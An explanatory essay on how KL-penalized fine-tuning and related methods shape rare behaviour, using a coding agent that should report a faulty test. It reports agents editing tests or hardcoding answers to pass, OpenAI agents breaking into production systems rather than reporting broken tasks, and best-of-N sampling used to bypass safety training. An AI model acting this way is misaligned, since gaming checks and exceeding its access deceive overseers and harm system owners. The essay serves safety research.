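# Can fine-tuning anchored to a reference model reach safe behaviour the base model rarely produces?

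## Fine-tuning, reference models and rare behaviour

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and keep to the rules of a task. Most methods reward some of a model's outputs over others, often with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed earlier version of the model, called the reference model. In theory, the fine-tuned model gives each response its probability under the reference model, scaled up or down according to the response's reward. If the reference model gives a safe response only once in a million attempts, training must therefore raise that response's probability a great deal to make it common, and may never sample it.

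A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to treat a language model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every response y.

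### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers and adjusts them to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is generally not yet suited to specific applications. A base model continues documents. It will answer a question or obey a rule when the preceding text makes that a likely continuation, but it has no special tendency to do either.

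Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People or other models write examples of the desired behaviour, called demonstrations, and training raises the probability the model assigns to them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. SFT maximizes the likelihood of demonstrated tokens, while reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of tokens that the model itself produced (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and trained the reward model on those picks, about 5,000 for style tasks and 60,000 for summarizing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable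 rewards (RLVR), a program grades the responses, for instance by running tests on code.

Two related methods are direct preference optimization (DPO) and best-of-N selection. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The term "reference-anchored fine-tuning" covers every method whose target distribution is a reweighted version of the reference model's.

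### Why there is a reference model

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so training that pushes its score far enough produces text for which the score is unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without penalizing distance from the original model, their model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". They wrote that the penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it also kept the continuations coherent and on topic.

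None of these reasons concerns safety, and an accident in the same project shows that the penalty has little to do with it. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that, in fluent prose, even when the opening was innocent.

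Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The choice matters for rare behaviour because an instruction-tuned model has been trained on demonstrations, and may already often give a response that the base model hardly ever gave.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each response, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average these logarithms over responses drawn from the new model:

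KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the reference model, the sum is over all responses y, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two outcomes, a report and anything else. If the reference model reports half the time and the trained model 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the reference model reports once in a million times, the divergence at the same 90% is 12.1 nats. Fine-tuning normally averages over the trained model's responses, as these figures do. Lambert notes that this version applies a large penalty where the trained model puts substantial probability on text that was improbable under the reference model. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead would give only 2.3 nats for the second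 change, because reports would hardly count in the average.

Training then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of β times the divergence in nats. At β = 0.1, raising the reporting rate from one in a million to 90% makes the penalty 1.2 units of reward.

### An agent that could cheat

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. Suppose one finds that a test for its work is faulty, so that correct code fails. It can still pass by writing the expected answer into the program or by editing the test file. The safe behaviour is to stop, leave the test alone and report the fault. Suppose also that the base model does this once in a million attempts.

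*ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and found that frontier models frequently cheat on them, with stronger models generally doing so more often. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) screened out models that seldom cheated, then gave eight frontier models nine problems with defective checks. The eight cheated in 23.6% of 360 runs. Gomez also recounts an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents met tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects, and eventually broke into the production systems of a major AI platform. OpenAI has since proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

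The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption about a base model, and at least one finished model does far better. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and a rule against cheating on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had gone through. This rate was measured after all of the model's training, so it doesn't show how often its base model would have reported the test. A low rate of cheating is also weaker evidence than a high rate of reporting, because an agent in Vaid's experiments could be honest without reporting the test, by submitting correct code that failed it.

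### What "rare" can mean

"Once in a million" is simplest to define per response, so that a million responses sampled from one prompt would contain one report on average. The count has to include every wording of the behaviour, because any single wording is extremely improbable. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, whether the answer is ordinary or strange.

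The same average over many prompts can come from very different situations. The model might report with a probability of one in a million on every prompt, or it might report reliably on one prompt in a million and almost never on the rest. In the second case, a developer who finds the right prompts can get as many reports as needed.

Rare behaviour is more likely to appear at some point in a long task. An agent with an independent one-in-a-million chance of reporting at each of a thousand steps would report in about one task in a thousand. Longer tasks also make it harder to keep a rule throughout. An agent that keeps a rule with a probability of 99.9% at each step gets through a thousand steps without a breach only 37% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports from experience that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities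 for unwanted actions. Behaviour can also be rare because it requires several moderately unlikely steps. If an agent has to notice the failure, trace it to the test, abandon the attempt and write the report, and each step has a 1 in 32 chance once the earlier ones have happened, it will complete all four in about one in a million attempts.

### Support, eliciting and creating

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Even very rare behaviour is almost always within a language model's support. The network gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the scores 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051. Even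 the negative score yields a positive probability, because an exponential never reaches zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability. Sampling software can reduce a probability to exactly zero by discarding the least likely tokens, but this doesn't change the model. So even if fine-tuning cannot leave the reference model's support, in this strict sense that limit excludes almost no behaviour.

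Researchers therefore now use a practical definition, under which a behaviour is outside the support if it does not appear in a feasible number of samples. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls this effective support and stresses that it depends on the sampling settings and budget. If each response has a probability s of containing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that chance is 0.8% with 8,192 samples, and raising it to 95% would take about three million. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the behaviour appears in none of 8,192 samples, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that s is below about 1 in 2,700.

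In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish between eliciting behaviour and creating it. Fine-tuning elicits a behaviour when it makes frequent something that samples from the model already show, and creates one when no feasible amount of sampling would have shown it beforehand. Neither is tied to a particular algorithm. SFT can create behaviour if its demonstrations come from a stronger model or a search, and reinforcement learning can elicit behaviour without creating any.

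The line between eliciting a behaviour and creating it depends on how many samples a laboratory can draw. A laboratory that can draw ten million should see about ten reports and will say that training elicited them, while one that stops at ten thousand will probably see none and say that training created them. Li and Liu accept this, and ask that claims about new capabilities specify the mechanism behind the gain. This weakens the distinction less than it seems to, because reinforcement learning also runs on a finite number of samples and in practice can't reach behaviour too rare to appear in them, whatever one calls it.

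Creation is harder in some cases than in others. A model may be able to read a test file, recognize a wrong expected value and write a clear bug report, yet never do all three unprompted in one attempt. Another model may lack one of these skills. Qu therefore measures the component skills separately. In experiments with small models on synthetic tasks, some models that could reliably perform every component still failed to improve under reinforcement learning when complete solutions never appeared in training. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the components, enough for the models to sometimes produce complete solutions, allowed large gains afterwards.

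### How fine-tuning can fail to deliver the behaviour

The objective may not favour reporting. A grader that counts only passed tests gives full marks to a cheat and none to a report, so better optimization leaves fewer reports. Graders of the kind OpenAI proposes would correct that, but the reward for reporting can still be too small to outweigh the penalty. If a report receives a reward of 1, everything else receives 0, and β = 0.1, a policy that reports 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.9 but a penalty of 1.2. The optimal policy reports in only about 2% of attempts, and a better training algorithm would only get closer to that rate.

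Training may also never find the behaviour, even when the objective favours it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When the games used for pretraining showed the timely switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it, and training reduced its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. These runs used no KL penalty, so the failure cannot be due to anchoring to the reference model. When the pretraining rate was 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch with four to eight times as much training.

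Finally, a model can behave well in training but not in new situations. Plaut, in a research agenda for AI safety, traces many safety failures to this problem and proposes that agents act cautiously when they detect unfamiliar conditions, for example by asking for help. Lambert describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model was trained on one kind of directions and tested on another. SFT reduced its accuracy per step on the new kind from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. Working with others can also change a model's behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of agents in teams who saw that a teammate's cheating had succeeded. Both groups had the same weights and the same instruction not to cheat.

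## What the penalized objective aims at

The best possible result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a simple formula, and anyone can work it out without training a model. For a single prompt, the average reward minus the penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Of all possible policies, the one that maximizes J is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

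Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is an exponential tilt of the reference model, meaning that each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes KL-regularized reinforcement learning, DPO and several other methods as attempts to solve this problem.

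### Deriving the exponential tilt

Take any policy π and compute its divergence from π\*. Substituting the formula for π\* gives

KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/β) · Σ π(y) · r(y) + ln Z

The first two terms on the right add up to −J(π)/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. It lowers J for every policy except π\*, which is therefore the unique optimum.

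The same identity ranks all the other policies, because a smaller divergence from π\* always means a higher score. A real network may not be able to represent π\* exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the best policy for such a network is the one with the smallest divergence from π\* among those it can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's complete run, with one reward for the whole sequence of steps, so y can stand for a single answer or an entire coding task.

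### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the exponential tilt, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π\* is the posterior. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive and β is 1, then π\* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also interprets the penalty this way, with a stronger penalty meaning a smaller update.

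On this reading, raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 99% takes evidence that favours it by a factor of about 99 million. Four independent positive results from a medical test would provide about that much evidence if the test were right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view separates two problems, choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and that either can go wrong without the other. They concede that this view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

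The view is less convincing as a reason to defer to the reference model about safety. A prior normally expresses someone's beliefs before seeing the evidence, whereas a base model's probabilities reflect how often a kind of text follows a prompt. If people seldom wrote bug reports in similar contexts, that is no argument against an agent writing them. The reference model deserves weight where it contains information that the reward lacks. It contains a lot of information about fluent text, but perhaps very little about whether to report a faulty test.

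### How much reward a rare behaviour needs

Divide an agent's responses into reports of the faulty test and everything else. Let p be the total probability of a report under the reference model, and suppose that every report earns Δ more reward than every other response. Adding up the tilted probabilities in each group gives the new reporting rate q:

q = p · exp(Δ/β) / [1 − p + p · exp(Δ/β)]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of reporting divided by the probability of not reporting:

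ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + Δ/β

The log-odds rise by exactly Δ/β, whatever their starting value. Reports therefore make up about half of all responses when p is about exp(−Δ/β), and they stay uncommon when p is well below that threshold. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, so the threshold is about one in 22,000.

| Reporting rate of the reference model | Optimal rate with Δ = 1 and β = 0.1 | Δ/β needed for a 99% rate | Divergence at a 99% rate |
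|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | 6.8 | 2.2 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 11.5 | 6.8 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 13.8 | 9.1 nats |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 16.1 | 11.3 nats |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 18.4 | 13.6 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 25.3 | 20.5 nats |

The outcome is very sensitive to β near the threshold. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the optimal rate for the one-in-a-million behaviour from 2.2% to 99.8%, though a weaker penalty also has drawbacks.

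GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction of this kind in a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two groups of good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The higher-reward answers were less probable under the reference model, with log-probabilities of about −5.95 against −4.05. According to the formula, the optimum should switch to favouring the higher-reward answers once β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The trained policies made this switch somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

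Real graders give more than two levels of reward, so Δ has to be the advantage over the strongest competitor. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a report, 0.5 for a successful cheat and 0 for an honest failure, and the reference model cheats in 10% of attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy cheats in 94% of attempts and reports in only 0.14%, although reports earn the highest reward.

Dymetman shows that the divergence approaches a ceiling of −ln p as q approaches 1. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the ceiling is 13.8 nats, so raising q from 99% to 99.9999% adds only about 0.2 nats. The reward has to rise much more, since Δ/β must go from 18.4 to 27.6. A developer who needs a behaviour to be almost perfectly reliable will therefore reach nearly all of the divergence long before reaching the limit on reward.

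Because the effect of β depends strongly on p, Dymetman recommends choosing a target rate and calculating β from it. With Δ = 1, a 90% target requires β = 0.45 if the reference model already succeeds half the time, and β = 0.23 if it succeeds a tenth of the time. By the same formula, a one-in-a-million behaviour requires β = 0.062. A developer using this method must first estimate p, which can be done by grading a batch of the reference model's responses, but for very rare behaviour the batch would have to contain millions.

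Whether 13.6 nats is a lot depends partly on where the reward comes from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true values of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K nats can then raise the average value by at most σ√(2K), which is 5.2σ for 13.6 nats. If the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons, the useful divergence is also limited to roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. By that estimate, 13.6 nats would require several hundred thousand relevant comparisons. This is probably too pessimistic for reporting, because the theory treats the values of responses as independent, whereas a reward model can learn what a bug report looks like and recognize new ones.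 A program that checks for reports needs no comparisons.

### Habits that must last a whole task

Suppose an agent should leave the test files alone at each of 20 steps, and the reference model does so half the time, independently at each step. The probability that the reference model leaves them alone at all 20 steps is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. Making the habit reliable adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence from the reference model at each step, for a total of 13.9 nats.

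Suppose the grader gives 1 for a task without a lapse and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then completes about 2.1% of tasks without a lapse. The chance of leaving the tests alone rises from 50% to only 51% at the first step, but to 99.995% at the last step if the agent has had no lapse in the first 19. Early in a run, the agent will probably fail later anyway, so behaving better raises the expected reward too little to justify much penalty. If it reaches the last step without a lapse, the whole reward depends on what it does there.

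Dividing the same reward among the steps gives a worse result. If the agent gets 1/20 for each step without a lapse, the log-odds at each step rise by only 0.5. The probability of keeping the habit at each step rises from 50% to 62%, and about one task in 13,000 has no lapses. A reward of 1 for every step, 20 in total, would be more than enough, since 99.9% of tasks would have no lapses. So for a long task, the reward for keeping a habit has to grow with the number of steps, or β has to shrink.

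These figures assume that the steps are independent. If the reference model instead touches the tests either throughout a task or not at all, half of all tasks are already free of lapses. Raising that share to nearly all tasks would require a KL divergence from the reference model of less than 0.7 nats. Developers need to measure whole tasks because single-step measurements cannot distinguish the two cases.

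### Best-of-N, quantilizers and other penalties

Best-of-N selection changes the output distribution without training. If the scorer always prefers a report, it selects one whenever the N samples include one. If the base model reports once in a million responses, selecting a report 99% of the time takes about 4.6 million samples per response. If the scorer gives all reports one score and all other responses a lower one, and breaks ties at random, the resulting distribution is exactly the exponential tilt with Δ/β = 18.4, so its divergence is the same 13.6 nats.

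Beirami and colleagues prove that ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N selection from the reference model, not the exact value, as earlier papers had assumed. At 4.6 million samples, the bound is 14.3 nats. They also report that N below 1,000 gives very good trade-offs between divergence and win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats one from the reference model. But a high win rate is poor evidence about rare behaviour. With N = 1,000, the win rate can reach 99.9% while the selected response is a report only 0.1% of the time.

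*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a version of best-of-n that chooses among the samples at random, favouring higher-scoring ones. As N grows, its distribution approaches the exponential tilt, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This convergence doesn't help with small batches, since 99.9% of batches of 1,000 contain no report to choose.

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by their score and samples from the top fraction f of the reference distribution. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/f. With f = 0.001, a report with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most 0.1%. Reaching 99% would require f to be about one in a million.

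Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers because maximizing an incomplete score can be dangerous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If the reference distribution would rarely cause a crash, a quantilizer causes one at most 1/f times as often. The same cap limits how much more often a quantilizer can produce rare safe behaviour. An f low enough to make a one-in-a-million report reliable would also let a one-in-a-million disaster become routine if the score ranked it highly.

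Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance can change the result completely. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability over the reference model's responses. For two outcomes, it is

χ² = (q − p)² / [p · (1 − p)]

For a given q, this cost grows like 1/p when p is small, whereas the KL cost grows like ln(1/p). Going from one in a million to 99% costs about 980,000 units of chi-squared divergence, compared with 13.6 nats. The optimal rate is

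q = p + p · (1 − p) · Δ/(2β)

as long as this is no more than 1. The rate rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. With Δ/β = 10, a one-in-a-million behaviour becomes a six-in-a-million behaviour, and a 99% rate would require Δ/β to be about two million.

Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's responses, has the opposite effect. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, reports reach 90%, whether they started at one in a million or one in a billion. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, may have estimated this reversed divergence by accident. The threshold of exp(−Δ/β) therefore applies to only one form of the penalty,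 and developers should check which form their code computes before relying on it. Under the reversed penalty, a rare way of exploiting the grader can become common just as easily.

### Can reweighting create behaviour?

According to *SAGE* (2026), fine-tuning anchored to a reference model raises the probability of rare correct answers only in proportion to their initial probability. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a method whose target is an exponential tilt of a frozen reference model. They prove that when two behaviours have no outputs in common and each earns a constant reward, the target can change the share of each but cannot create or eliminate either.

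Both claims are correct, but they restrict less than they seem to. A probability that grows in proportion to its starting value can still grow enormously. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used, and at that setting a reward difference of only 0.1 between two responses changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The objective rules out a behaviour only if its starting probability is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a language model.

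There is also a general reply. Choose any target distribution μ that has the same support as the reference model, and set the reward to

r(y) = β · ln[μ(y)/π₀(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for the exponential tilt cancels π₀ and leaves μ. Every distribution with the same support as π₀ is therefore the optimum for some reward, including a distribution under which the model nearly always does something the reference model almost never does.

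The available rewards set the limit. For a policy that reports 99% of the time, starting from one in a million and with β = 0.1, the equation gives a reward of 1.38 for a report and −0.46 for anything else, a difference of 1.84. A grader that scores from 0 to 1 cannot produce that difference, and the highest reporting rate it can make optimal is 2.2%. In general, if the rewards span a range R, no behaviour's odds can rise by a factor of more than exp(R/β). Doubling the scores would be enough here, and has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

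GX-Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. It gives a bonus to each good answer to which the reference model assigns low probability, equal to β times the gap between that answer's log-probability under the reference model and that of a more probable good answer. The bonus makes all the good answers equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments with language models and with models that generate chemical structures, the method improved the quality and variety of the outputs. However, the algorithm calculates bonuses only for answers in the current batch, so a behaviour that training never samples gets none.

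It is also hard to specify μ in full, because computing the reward above requires knowing the desired probability of every response. A developer who knew that would almost have the finished model already. It is much easier to build a grader that recognizes reports and gives them a large reward. This sets how often the agent reports, while the reference model still determines the relative probabilities of equally rewarded reports.

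The reply also assumes that the network can represent the target. Dymetman gives an example where it can't, using three-token sequences that pass if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the full variety of passing sequences. It can still pass reliably by always writing the same sequence, and a weak penalty pushes it towards such narrow solutions. This would be a smaller problem for reporting a faulty test than for creative writing, because a developer can accept repetitive wording if the reports are frequent and accurate.

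### Unsafe behaviour shrinks but never disappears

The same formula applies, with a negative Δ, to behaviour that earns less reward than the alternatives. Suppose the reference model cheats in half of its attempts and cheating earns a reward 1 lower than anything else. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy cheats about once in 22,000 attempts. A stronger punishment lowers the rate further, but no finite reward difference brings it to zero, because the exponential factor is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimal policy. The paper presents this as an advantage because it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs.

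Reducing the cheating rate from one half to nearly zero requires less than 0.7 nats of divergence from the reference model, because that model already assigns substantial probability to not cheating. The required divergence becomes large only when nearly everything the reference model does is unsafe.

A small remaining rate can still matter in a system that handles many tasks. One cheat in 22,000 attempts is about 45 in a million. An attacker can also exploit a small rate by trying repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-N selection effectively to bypass a model's safety training. If each response had a 1 in 22,000 chance of being harmful, an attacker who drew 10,000 responses would get at least one harmful response 37% of the time, and an attacker who drew 100,000 would get one 99% of the time.

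An attacker can also change the prompt. The tilt shifts the log-odds by Δ/β from their value under the reference model for that prompt. If an unusual prompt makes the reference model cheat in 99.995% of attempts, the same reward difference lowers that rate only to about 50%.

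## Weakening or removing the penalty

If the penalty outweighs the reward for a rare behaviour, one remedy is to lower β. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 made the one-in-a-million report nearly certain at the optimum. At β = 0 there is no penalty. As Dymetman points out, the objective is then the expected reward alone, which doesn't depend on the base model. If reports earn the highest reward, a policy that always reports is optimal, however rarely the base model reports.

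Many developers now train without the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among recent systems whose developers dropped the penalty.

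### Training runs with little or no penalty

The reported effects on accuracy are mixed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 in the second stage of a run. The penalty pulled the model back to near-zero divergence from the reference, and its score on a mathematics competition then improved little. The developers released models trained with β = 0. In *AGPO* (2026), removing a penalty of 0.001 raised single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 28.5% to 30.1%. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeded barely changed, at 76.6% and 76.8%. But without the penalty, performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

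Other runs needed some penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without one, and a penalty as small as β = 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries and lowered β in stages from 0.005 to zero. This gave about 2% better accuracy than using no penalty and slowed the loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Without a penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. Losing variety is a particular problem for rare behaviour, because training can only reward behaviour the model still produces.

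The Skywork result is surprising if one takes the formula for the optimum literally, because at β = 0.001 a divergence of 14 nats should lower the objective by only 0.014 units of reward. But Skywork added the penalty to the training loss token by token, where its effect also depends on the strength of the reward signal. The same β can therefore be negligible in one setup and dominant in another.

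None of these experiments measured a rare safe behaviour. They mostly used rewards that a program could check, which give the model less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

### How a flawed reward gets worse as β falls

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model. When the fine-tuned model moves far from the reference model, its reward score can keep rising while the true quality of its outputs falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization.

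The exponential tilt shows why a lower β makes this worse. Suppose a grader gives 1 for an accurate report of a faulty test, but 1.1 for a confident report that blames the wrong test. Everything else gets 0. The reference model writes accurate reports once in a million attempts and wrong ones once in a hundred million. The optimal policy is then:

| β | Accurate reports | Wrong reports | Everything else |
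|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.06% | 97.8% |
| 0.05 | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 60% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 99.5% | about 0% |

Wrong reports outnumber accurate ones when β falls below 0.1/ln 100, or about 0.022. Accurate reports never exceed about 93% of responses at any β. If the reference model produced both kinds equally often, wrong reports would outnumber accurate ones at every β. Lowering β works only while the reference model produces the desired behaviour often enough, compared with the responses the grader wrongly favours, to make up for its lower score.

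Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the true value plus an error, and study how the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become unlikely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

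For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. A reward above 10,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence, because the policy behaves normally the other 99.9% of the time. If the high rewards are all errors, the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

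If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

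Independence is the less plausible assumption, as they acknowledge. Gao and colleagues had earlier found over-optimization with learned reward models, which could not happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent of response quality. Errors may instead be largest on mediocre or bad responses. A grader that scores from 0 to 1 avoids the heavy-tail problem, since no error can exceed 1, but it can still give full marks to a wrong report.

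### Replacing KL with a stricter penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL divergence is too weak a constraint when training relies on a fixed set of human comparisons. The relevant measure, C, is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the new policy's responses. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is e, its average absolute error on the new policy's responses can be as large as √(C · e).

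For a policy that raises reports from one in a million to 99%, C is about 980,000. Suppose the reward model is off by 1 on every report and correct on everything else. Its mean squared error under the reference model is one in a million, so it would look excellent in testing, but it would be wrong on 99% of the new policy's outputs. It would be hard to tell this from the KL divergence, which is 13.6 nats.

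Chi-squared divergence is a much stronger warning sign because it equals C − 1. Huang and colleagues combine it with KL in χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln z, where z is the probability ratio, with z + ln z and limits extreme values. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

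In a test on summarizing posts, χPO and DPO had similar win rates (56.5% and 55.8%) after one pass through the data at β = 0.05. After four passes, χPO's win rate had fallen to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO stayed at about 51% to 53% at every training length tested, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four.

This is good evidence that the stricter penalty makes a low β safer, but it reduces errors about rare responses largely by keeping those responses rare. Even at β = 0.005, the limit allows the probability of a report to rise from one in a million to only about 200 in a million. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for rare behaviour. The number of comparisons needed to match a given policy grows in proportion to C, so matching one that reliably reports could take hundreds of thousands of times as much data as matching one that stays near the reference.

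### Correcting the reward first

Another option is to keep the weak penalty and correct the judge where training will exploit it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, assume a cheap judge and a small budget for expert labels. Labelling typical responses from the base model rarely reveals the judge's errors on rare responses. Their method therefore samples from a distribution they call the envelope, which starts from the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce and gives extra weight to that policy's less probable responses. Experts label these samples, and developers use the labels to correct the judge before the real training begins.

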